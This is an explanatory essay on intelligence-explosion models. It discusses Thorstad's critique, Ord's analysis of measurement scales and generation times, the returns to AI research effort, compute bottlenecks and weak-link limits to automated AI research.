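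These criticisms succeed against Bostrom's use of the historical record, but they do not show that an explosion won't happen. Thorstad claims only that the case for one is too weak to justify much confidence. Progress can accelerate even as research gets harder if research effort grows faster than the difficulty, as it might when machines do the research. Which grows faster is a quantitative question, and we cannot settle it with a general presumption against extraordinary claims.

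Another reply is to defend a more modest claim. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for safety as the strong one, has better arguments behind it and is less exposed to the objections. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly produce changes that matter for safety in a short time. Thorstad anticipated part of this reply. He warned that anyone who gives up the extreme version also loses some of its support for the claim that a machine could overpower humanity, and must argue for that claim separately.

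### What would "twice as intelligent" mean?

Thorstad's evidence that intelligence lags behind computing power comes from a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022). They found that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, the computing power used had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. For chess and Go, they measured performance by Elo rating, the standard scale for ranking players.

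Elo is a logarithmic scale, as Ord points out. Underneath it is a measure of strength defined by the odds of winning, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Suppose that a chess program starts level with an opponent whose strength never changes, and gains 100 points a year. Leaving draws aside, its progress looks like this:

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
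|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Over the same games, the rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of games won flattens out just below 100%. Nothing about chess makes one of these the true measure of ability, so the claim that the program "became twice as good" has no fixed meaning until somebody names the scale.

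This weakens Thorstad's comparison for the two board games, where measuring by odds would make performance grow exponentially too. It is an equally serious problem for the proportionality thesis. Suppose three generations of machines score 100, 110 and 121, a steady gain of 10%. If we instead take the base-10 logarithm of each score, they get 2.000, 2.041 and 2.083, and the percentage gains are about 2% and shrinking. Chalmers conceded that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He asked readers to choose a measure on which the conclusion keeps its ordinary meaning.

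Thorstad also challenged his opponents to find a measure of performance that shows consistent exponential growth. One candidate is the time horizon that the research organisation METR reports, which is based on how long tasks take a skilled person and how reliably an AI system can complete them. Ord describes its recent growth as exponential or perhaps faster. That meets the challenge as Thorstad worded it, but a system with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as good at designing AI. Ord adds that a system could have an infinite time horizon without being as intelligent as a person, because it might succeed at every task of the kinds tested and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

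Some conclusions survive a change of scale. If a quantity grows beyond every limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm, and Ord shows that the mathematical condition for such growth is the same on both scales. Growth that levels off, as with Chalmers's gains of 10%, 5% and 2.5%, also levels off on both. But whether growth is faster than exponential can depend entirely on the scale. Even the conclusion about infinite growth fails when one of the scales has a ceiling. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite as its accuracy reaches 100%, without anything extraordinary happening.

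Comparing dates avoids much of the difficulty of measuring intelligence. Ord considers a case in which self-improvement speeds up progress tenfold, so that one year brings advances that people alone would have taken a decade to make. Any scale that ranks the successive systems in the same order gives the same factor of ten. An intelligence explosion can therefore be defined as years of progress compressed into months, without a unit of intelligence. This definition still requires an estimate of when people would have reached the same point without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

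## When does a redesign cycle speed up, and when does it fade?

A redesign cycle speeds up if each improvement takes less time than the last, and fades if each takes more. Ord illustrates an extreme speed-up with a simple case based on *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on them take over all the work of keeping this up. After the first doubling the AI systems think twice as fast, so they need only one year for the second doubling, half a year for the third, and so on. The times add up to

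2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so computers would become infinitely fast after four years. The twentieth doubling would take two minutes, which is plainly too short to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, had a more gradual model in mind. The price of computing would halve every four years while people did the research, and faster once machines joined them:

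d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.173 × *c*

Here *c* is the size of the research community, with the human one counted as 1, *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, and *R* is the rate of spending on machines. The community grows by the computing power the money buys, and computing power per dollar improves in proportion to the size of the community. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all the human computer scientists have, and *c* reaches infinity after about 4½ years. With a tenth of the spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes about 21½, which is less than five times as long as with full spending.

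Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, because in science, he wrote, an infinity usually means that the equations have stopped being valid. His own equations relied on engineers continuing to find new technologies, as they had in moving from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He still thought it very likely that the community's capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

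### The standard equation

Solomonoff also assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Most current models drop that assumption. They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain technological progress, which Chan and colleagues write as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ.

*A* is *software quality*, a measure of how much AI ability or AI work a fixed amount of compute yields, and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, the proportion by which *A* rises per unit of time:

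growth rate = *E*^λ / *A*^β.

The growth rate rises with the number of researchers and falls with past progress. If the number of researchers were constant and β were 1, the growth rate would halve each time *A* doubled, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. Jones attributed technology's steady growth to growth in the human population and, with it, the number of researchers.

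AI could close this loop, because better software directly increases the supply of researchers. If a software improvement halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Under full automation, when AI systems do all the research, *E* is then proportional to *A*. Substituting *E* = *kA* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*p*, where *p* = 1 + λ − β,

and *c* is a constant. The growth rate is now *c* × *A*^(λ − β), so everything depends on which exponent is larger. If λ exceeds β, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, which is called *super-exponential growth*. If the two are equal, *A* grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. If β is larger, the growth rate falls.

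The ratio *r* = λ/β, known as the *returns to research effort*, gives the same test in one number. The cycle speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, the exponent *p*, which also has its threshold at 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, for example, λ/β is 2 and *p* is 1.3.

The step from *A* to *E* is simple only when *A* measures how efficiently AI systems run. Some software progress instead reduces the compute needed for training, so a company can train a more capable system with the same chips. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that greater ability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which they call potentially questionable. Ord says the equation describes an explosion of labour, because it increases the number of researchers without making any of them more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower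 bound, since AI systems could also devote some of their effort to becoming more intelligent.

### Nine doublings in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, roughly the time in which software progress alone now halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only about 76% as long. Nine doublings take

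4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then *A* is 512 times its starting value and the growth rate has risen more than tenfold. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks.

Other exponents give very different results from the same start. The table shows how long some of the doublings take, in months:

| Doubling | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = β | λ = 0.8, β = 1.0 |
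|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 4.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine | 17 | 40.5 | 75 |

Even in the last column, where *r* is 0.8, software becomes 512 times better in a little over six years. When a cycle fades, the percentage growth rate of *A* falls, but *A* keeps rising for as long as the equation holds.

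The 17 months are an illustration, not a forecast. They are counted from full automation, whenever that happens. The 4.5 months describe progress at companies whose staff and computing power are both growing fast, and a cycle with a fixed stock of chips would not have that help. On the other hand, the example leaves out any sudden jump in research labour when millions of AI researchers replace thousands of people. It also treats progress as smooth.

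In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), improvements instead arrive at random times, and more often as *A* rises. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, and with each improvement doubling *A*, *A* reaches infinity after 19 months on average, only two months after the ninth doubling. It does so before 9.7 months in 5% of cases and after 31.9 months in another 5%. If each improvement raises *A* by only 1%, the middle 90% of cases fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. So even if λ and β were known exactly, the date of an explosion would be much harder to predict if it depended on a few big breakthroughs than if it came from many routine improvements.

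### Can twice the researchers do more than twice the work?

A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6. But economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, to allow for duplicated work and similar losses, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does the same.

If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, *r* would be 0.99, so the cycle would fade very slightly and nine doublings would take about 42 months. But lowering λ alone would be wrong, because both numbers come from the same historical data. If β were 0.72 when λ was 1, *r* would still be 1.39, and nine doublings would take about 21 months. The cycle speeds up when *r*, the ratio of λ to β, is above 1, at a rate that depends on the difference between the two exponents.

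Solomonoff gave a reason why λ might really exceed 1 for machines. In an afterthought to his essay, he suggested that multiplying a machine's capacity by some number would multiply its scientific output by much more, because its parts would share knowledge far more fully than scientists who have to talk to one another. He preferred two experts "in the same head" to two in the same room. Teams of agents that communicate in text don't yet have this advantage. It also can't explain the figure of 1.40, because people did the research in the fields that figure describes. A likelier explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimate of the researchers' effect includes progress that came partly from chips.

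### Acceleration without infinity

When *p* is above 1, the standard equation produces a *finite-time singularity*, meaning that a quantity reaches infinity on a definite date. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec first assumed that computer speed grows exponentially with the world's knowledge. If people add to that knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially over time, as it had done for decades. If computers add to it in proportion to their speed, speed reaches infinity on a definite date. Moravec admitted that his first assumption was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. The singularity remained when speed grew only as the square of knowledge, but disappeared when speed was proportional to knowledge.

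He later found a neater version of the same result. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), the equation

d*x*/d*t* = *x*^((*n* + 1)/*n*), starting from *x* = 1,

reaches infinity at time *n*. With an exponent of 2 this happens at time 1, with 1.1 at time 10, and with 1.01 at time 100. Any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, but an exponent close to 1 puts it far into the future. In practice a *p* of 1.01 would look almost exactly like ordinary exponential growth for a long time.

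Kurzweil wanted acceleration without the infinity. He found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book, he proposed an equation that in essence is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* log *A*.

Kurzweil justified this by analogy with networks. Each user of the internet benefits when it grows, but doubling its size does not double its value to any one user. Kurzweil took that value to be proportional to the logarithm of the number of users, *n*, which makes the total value proportional to *n* log *n*. Ord gives a similar argument for research. If each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of colleagues, the total contribution also follows this *n* log *n* form.

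Under Kurzweil's equation, each doubling of *A* adds a constant amount to the growth rate, whereas in the standard equation it multiplies the growth rate. The doubling times then shrink roughly in the pattern 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. Twenty doublings take about 7 years and a thousand take about 15, but the total time grows without limit as doublings are added, so *A* is finite on every date. In the case that opened this section, infinitely many doublings fitted into four years. Both patterns start with doubling times of 2 years and 1 year, so an observer who had seen only those two doublings could not tell which pattern was under way.

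Small changes to the equation can change the outcome. Moravec showed that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back, and Ord notes that even mild duplication of effort or a small rise in the difficulty of ideas could remove the acceleration. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* also derives accelerating growth by assuming that spending on computing grows exponentially, which requires money from outside the cycle. With constant spending, the same equations give ordinary exponential growth.

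### Every round takes time

All of these equations treat improvement as continuous, so a discovery speeds up research immediately. But developers have to train, test and install a better model before it can do any research. Ord calls the time for one full turn of this cycle the *generation time*. He compares the cycle to the howl of a microphone placed near its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel back, although it seems to rise smoothly. Those steps are too short to matter, but the steps in AI development can last for months.

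Ord proves that a cycle made of separate rounds reaches infinity on a definite date only if it meets two conditions:

1. The rounds become shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any fixed limit.

Rounds of 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year and so on meet the first condition because they add up to two years, but rounds of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on do not, because their total grows without limit. If every round must take at least some minimum time, even a minute, there is no singularity, however much each round achieves. The second condition is much easier to meet. A cycle that gains only one unit per round eventually passes every limit, so it would reach infinity in a finite time if its rounds shortened fast enough.

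Generation time (the length of a round) is easy to confuse with doubling time (how long *A* takes to double). Suppose every round takes three months and squares *A*, so that *A* goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 within a year. The four rounds contain one, two, four and eight doublings, so the average doubling time falls from three months in the first round to about 11 days in the fourth. It keeps falling towards zero in later rounds, but *A* is finite on every date because only four rounds fit into a year.

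The later part of the 17-month example has this problem, because the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, far less than a three-month training run. Companies could avoid it by shortening the rounds, for instance through post-training, or by achieving several doublings in each round. If they can do neither in the early stages, and improved AI researchers start work only at the end of each three-month round, the ninth doubling comes after about 27 months instead of 17, given the same exponents and starting pace.

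Li and colleagues reach Ord's conclusion by a different method. They keep the standard equation but make research labour depend on earlier software quality, because deployment takes time. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity. Growth is still extremely fast. With a delay of three months and *r* at 1.39, the logarithm of *A* eventually doubles every 6.4 months. If *A* had reached 1,000 times its starting value by then, it would pass a million times that starting value after another 6.4 months and a trillion times after 6.4 more.

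Ord's theorem rules out very little that anybody seriously expected. He doubts that any researcher in the field believes the infinity will occur, and Chan and colleagues describe it as the point where their model breaks down. The 1960 population model that Thorstad cites had a similar equation, and its date for infinity, 13 November 2026, has now passed. The theorem is useful in practice because it identifies the importance of generation time, which companies can measure from their records, unlike the "intelligence" of their models. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier laboratories to report their generation times.

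### From speeding up to levelling off

Ord expects an explosion with a minimum generation time to have four phases. At first, people do the research and *A* grows exponentially. As AI systems take over more of the work, generations become shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations are about as short as they can be, the growth rate stops rising, and *A* grows exponentially again, but much faster. Finally, *A* approaches some upper limit and levels off.

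Suppose every round improves *A* by 50%. With one round a year, *A* grows by half each year. If AI systems cut the round to a month and can shorten it no further, *A* grows about 130-fold each year. Growth accelerates only while the rounds are getting shorter, but once they take a month, each year brings as much progress as twelve years did before. This assumes that each round yields the same percentage gain. If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth would be linear once the rounds could get no shorter.

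The simplest equation for the final stage is the logistic one,

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* × (1 − *A*/*K*),

where *K* is the ceiling. If *K* is 1,000 times the starting level, the growth rate is still 99% of *k* when *A* has reached 10. It falls to half of *k* at 500 and a tenth at 900. For most of the climb there is little sign that a ceiling exists.

Ord lists several possible ceilings, at very different levels. The highest would be the limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to learn some facts and cannot predict a chaotic system far ahead. Resources come next, since our solar system has only one star to supply energy. Lower ceilings might come from silicon chips, from neural networks as a type of program, or from a lack of training data on subjects that people rarely write down. The process might also stall before reaching any of these, because the AI system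 that started it had some weakness or because the growing system became too complex to improve.

A machine that levelled off at one of the lower ceilings could be far more capable than people but still far from omniscient. Two explosions that started from different systems might also end at different levels. Chan and colleagues agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1 because computing has physical limits, but they are unsure how much progress is possible before then.

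A short series of measurements taken while AI was improving would not be enough to tell which course it was on without strong assumptions about the equation, because an explosion depends on how growth changes over the whole period. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rates that rise from 10% to 20% and then 30%. If this pattern continued, *A* would remain finite on every date, although many readers of the economic models would take it as a sign of growth towards infinity.

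Even distinguishing acceleration from steady growth takes time. Li and colleagues studied an ideal observer who knows the starting pace, sees every improvement as it happens, and knows how much each one would speed up the next if the cycle were accelerating. If each improvement doubles *A* and the exponents are those of Chan and colleagues, Li and colleagues' formula implies that this observer must see at least six improvements to decide with a 5% error rate. By then, only about a fifth of the expected time to the singularity is left. With smaller, more frequent improvements, the observer could decide while most of that time remained. But real observers see product releases and benchmark scores, and they don't know the parameters in advance.

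### Cheaper researchers and more able ones

The standard equation combines all software progress in one number, so enough copies of a weak researcher can always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It replaces the single number with *efficiency*, which is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks that AI systems can already do, and *capability*, which is the share of research tasks they can do at all.

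In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If efficiency alone improves, the tasks that only people can do still limit overall progress. When only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks. For example, compute that can run 1,000 AI researchers provides 20 for each of 50 tasks, but only 10 for each of 100. Because the total number of AI researchers stays fixed, they cannot keep up as ideas become harder to find.

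Each part has its own version of *r*:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Here η measures how quickly efficiency rises as AI technology advances, and μ measures how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. As before, σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. The cycle speeds up only if both returns exceed 1, and the smaller one determines the long-run acceleration. In the model, some tasks always remain for people, but the cycle can still speed up if their share shrinks fast enough.

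The paper estimates efficiency returns and capability returns from recent trends. Staff at leading AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year, while the amount of work that AI systems do with the same compute has grown about 2.5-fold. Efficiency has therefore grown only slightly faster than research effort, which puts the efficiency returns at 1.07. For capability, the paper uses METR's time horizon and the lengths of the tasks METR tests. It calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI systems take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. Excluding the progress that came from growing compute, the capability returns are 3.45.

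Both figures are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49%, only the capability returns did in 37%, only the efficiency returns did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. The paper warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs reflect noisy estimates of past progress. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the combinations, which is a more robust finding. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

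According to this model, the open question for forecasters is how quickly AI systems become cheaper to run at a given level of performance. New abilities attract the most attention, but the model implies that they are probably improving fast enough already. This result depends partly on how the model separates efficiency from new abilities. If an AI system does a task better than before, the model counts that as efficiency, even if the system now has better judgement about research than any living scientist. It therefore leaves out an explosion that starts with superhuman judgement.

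Returns of 1.07 would also produce a very slow explosion. In the standard equation, with β at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 34 months, compared with 40.5 at a constant pace. The growth rate rises tenfold only after 47 doublings, which take about seven years and multiply *A* by more than 100 trillion. AI would probably reach one of Ord's ceilings long before that. An *r* slightly above 1 is enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or compute. But compressing years of progress into months requires an *r* well above 1, or a large jump in speed when machines first take over the research.

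The model also includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats experimental compute as a separate input, and finds that if extra labour is a poor substitute for it, an *r* above 1 is no longer enough for the cycle to speed up.

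## Would harder problems and scarce resources stop the acceleration?

Whether AI progress would speed up once machines did the research depends partly on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a constant rate. As Chan and colleagues summarise the evidence, computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same pace, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. AI research has also used up some of its easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

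But a cycle can speed up even though each discovery takes more work than the last. For example, research effort on computer chips rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, a rise that Thorstad cites against the singularity hypothesis. That is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or some 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of the transistor count, which would put *r*, the returns to research effort, at about 5. That figure is too high for a cycle driven by labour alone, because Bloom and colleagues counted all research spending, including equipment. Still, it shows that research can get much harder while *r* stays well above 1.

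### Estimating *r* from the past

In the standard equation, the growth rate of software quality is *E*^λ / *A*^β, where *E* is research effort and *A* is software quality. If the growth rate stays constant while effort rises, the top and bottom of that fraction must be growing equally fast. It follows that

*r* = λ/β = growth rate of *A* / growth rate of *E*.

Suppose research effort grew fourfold over some period while software became eight times as efficient. Output doubled three times while input doubled twice, so *r* is 1.5. The method needs only two growth rates, but both are hard to measure.

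Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for three fields of AI. They used the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort and took the rate of software progress from earlier studies. Their central estimates lay between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models the estimate was 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it was 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09, and for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include values below 1, so the data for those two fields are compatible with a cycle that fades.

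Computer chess has better data because ratings record how the programs improved year by year, while the other fields have only an average rate of progress. A 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues also gave chess programs a lower estimate of *r*, 0.83, with an interval from about 0.53 to 1.12.

Counting papers also misses work borrowed from other fields. For instance, language models use "residual connections", which owe a lot to computer vision, but the researchers who developed them do not appear in the count for language models. Chan and colleagues point out that such omissions distort *r* only if the missing fields grew at a different rate from those in the count.

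Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI after November 2022. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. They gave compute about two thirds of the weight, because about two thirds of the research money goes on it. In logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into steady addition, the ratio is

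1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This is almost exactly the threshold. This estimate may also be inaccurate, since OpenAI benefits from academic research as well, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including academia would lower the growth rate of the inputs and raise *r*.

### Did growing compute do part of the work?

These estimates all come from years when compute grew very fast. If some of the progress credited to better software depended on that growth, *r* would be lower in a cycle with a fixed stock of chips.

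Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found strong signs of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work had estimated that training methods for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To trace these gains, Gundlach's team took a small modern model, replaced its improved parts with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference. When the team added innovations they had not tested themselves, they could still explain less than a hundredfold gain for small models.

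They found most of the missing gains by comparing models at several sizes. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. To reach a fairly easy error target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a harder target, it needed 29 times as much, and extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gave 77 times. The same invention therefore saved more compute as developers trained larger models.

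At the compute levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else | about 2.6 |

The first two depend on scale and together account for 88% of the gain, measured in logarithms. The figures rest on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, while leading models have many billions.

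The effect on *r* could be large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, assumes for its own rough calculation that research effort and efficiency both triple each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. It also reports estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. With the same growth in effort, *r* would be 0.83 for the largest models and 0.37 for small ones.

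Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case. Models of AI progress usually assume that a system's capability is *A* × *T*, where *A* is the efficiency of its algorithms and *T* is the compute used to train it. Suppose instead that

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where min(*A*, *T*) means whichever of the two is smaller. If *T* is 100 and *A* is 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling *A* to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but doubling it again adds nothing, because there is not enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. In such a world, millions of automated researchers could fill a library with brilliant training methods that no existing data centre was large enough to exploit.

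They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because that is what they were looking for. With compute growing several-fold a year, a method that suited small training runs would soon have been useless to a leading company, and researchers with little compute could not have tested a method that only worked in large runs. If chips became scarce, companies would have reason to look for algorithms that get more out of the same hardware, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but no leading company has yet had to work that way. A company whose compute stopped growing would also keep its existing compute, which is enormous by past standards, and could keep looking for improvements that work at that scale.

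### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Researchers also use compute to test their ideas, since finding out whether a training method works usually means training a model with it. A million new researchers with no extra chips might therefore spend most of their time waiting for experiments. But they might choose experiments more carefully and learn more from each one.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace compute. Economists express this as an *elasticity of substitution*. An elasticity of zero means that extra researchers are useless without extra compute, and a high one means that either can largely make up for a shortage of the other. When chips are fixed in number and AI systems do all the research, the elasticity determines what it takes for progress to keep accelerating:

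| Elasticity | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | *r* is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | *r* is above 1 divided by labour's share of the input |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as research advances |

In the middle case, *r* has to be above 3 if labour's share is a third. Ho and Whitfill make the same adjustment by dividing their estimates by three, which brings all of them below 1. The last condition is even harder to meet. If it held, human researchers could have set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

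Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from how AI companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, wages at AI companies rose while the price of compute fell steeply. If researchers and compute are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. In data from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years in all, compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, an elasticity of 2.58. On this evidence, a shortage of chips need not stop the acceleration.

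They then assumed instead that progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, since an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. Each of those large experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though computation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make extra researchers nearly useless without more large experiments.

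The data are not good enough to show which of these two answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. That ratio came from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they admit, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

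The more optimistic estimate is fragile too. It dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way. That puts it below the threshold, although they describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar.

How much that matters depends on how far below 1 the elasticity is. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, and works out that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The same kind of formula, with compute and labour given equal weight at the start, produces these ceilings:

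| Elasticity | Greatest possible speed-up from labour alone |
|---|---|
| 0.89 | about 300 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | none |

A 30-fold speed-up would fit a year of progress into 12 days. This pace could not last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort could not rise further. Several years' worth of progress might still happen before it slowed. With an elasticity of 0.5, there would be no explosion.

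Better software might also loosen the limit. If an improvement halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can test twice as many such models on the same chips. Both inputs to research then grow, so the elasticity matters much less. This works if the test models only have to reach a certain level of ability. If each experiment has to use a certain fraction of the compute in the largest training run, a more efficient algorithm doesn't let the company run more experiments.

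Whether progress keeps accelerating therefore depends a good deal on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they could draw reliable conclusions from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, they could run a thousand experiments with the compute now needed for one. But that would be a one-time gain, and to sustain the acceleration, AI systems would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller experiments.

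Small models have sometimes been a good guide to larger ones and sometimes a bad one. Gundlach and colleagues tested several sizes of model under 30 million weights and could see the Transformer's advantage growing with size. But in 2020 researchers at OpenAI used small models to work out how companies should divide compute between larger models and more data, and got the balance wrong. The mistake mattered little in the range they had tested but more in larger models, and a team at Google DeepMind published a correction two years later. Experiments could settle more of this dispute than further analysis of old spending figures. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each group discovers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff,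 twice the compute, or both.

### The tasks that machines cannot do

Amdahl's law also applies to work that machines cannot do. If people still do 10% of a research project at their old speed, the project can go at most ten times as fast, even if machines do the rest instantly.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a model of economic growth. They treated production and research as sets of tasks in which plenty of one cannot fully make up for a lack of another. As machines get faster, their tasks take up a smaller share of the total time and cost, and the slow tasks take up a larger one. In the example, the human tasks go from a tenth of the project's time to all of it. Growth then depends on the slowest essential tasks, which economists call *weak links*. For this reason, Aghion and colleagues emphasised full automation as the condition for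 explosive growth. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti continued this work in a 2026 paper subtitled *How weak links tame the growth explosion*.

The tenfold limit assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If tasks can partly replace one another, to the degree that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* initially assumes, the limit would be about 370 times what people could do alone. Nobody has measured the degree of substitution for AI research, and the paper takes its value from a model of the whole economy.

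The limit also rises as machines take over more tasks. Cutting the human share from 10% to 1% raises the strictest limit from 10 to 100. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use this to answer the weak-link argument in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They model an economy in which discoveries in one field make research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research. They find that weak links do not prevent explosive growth if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

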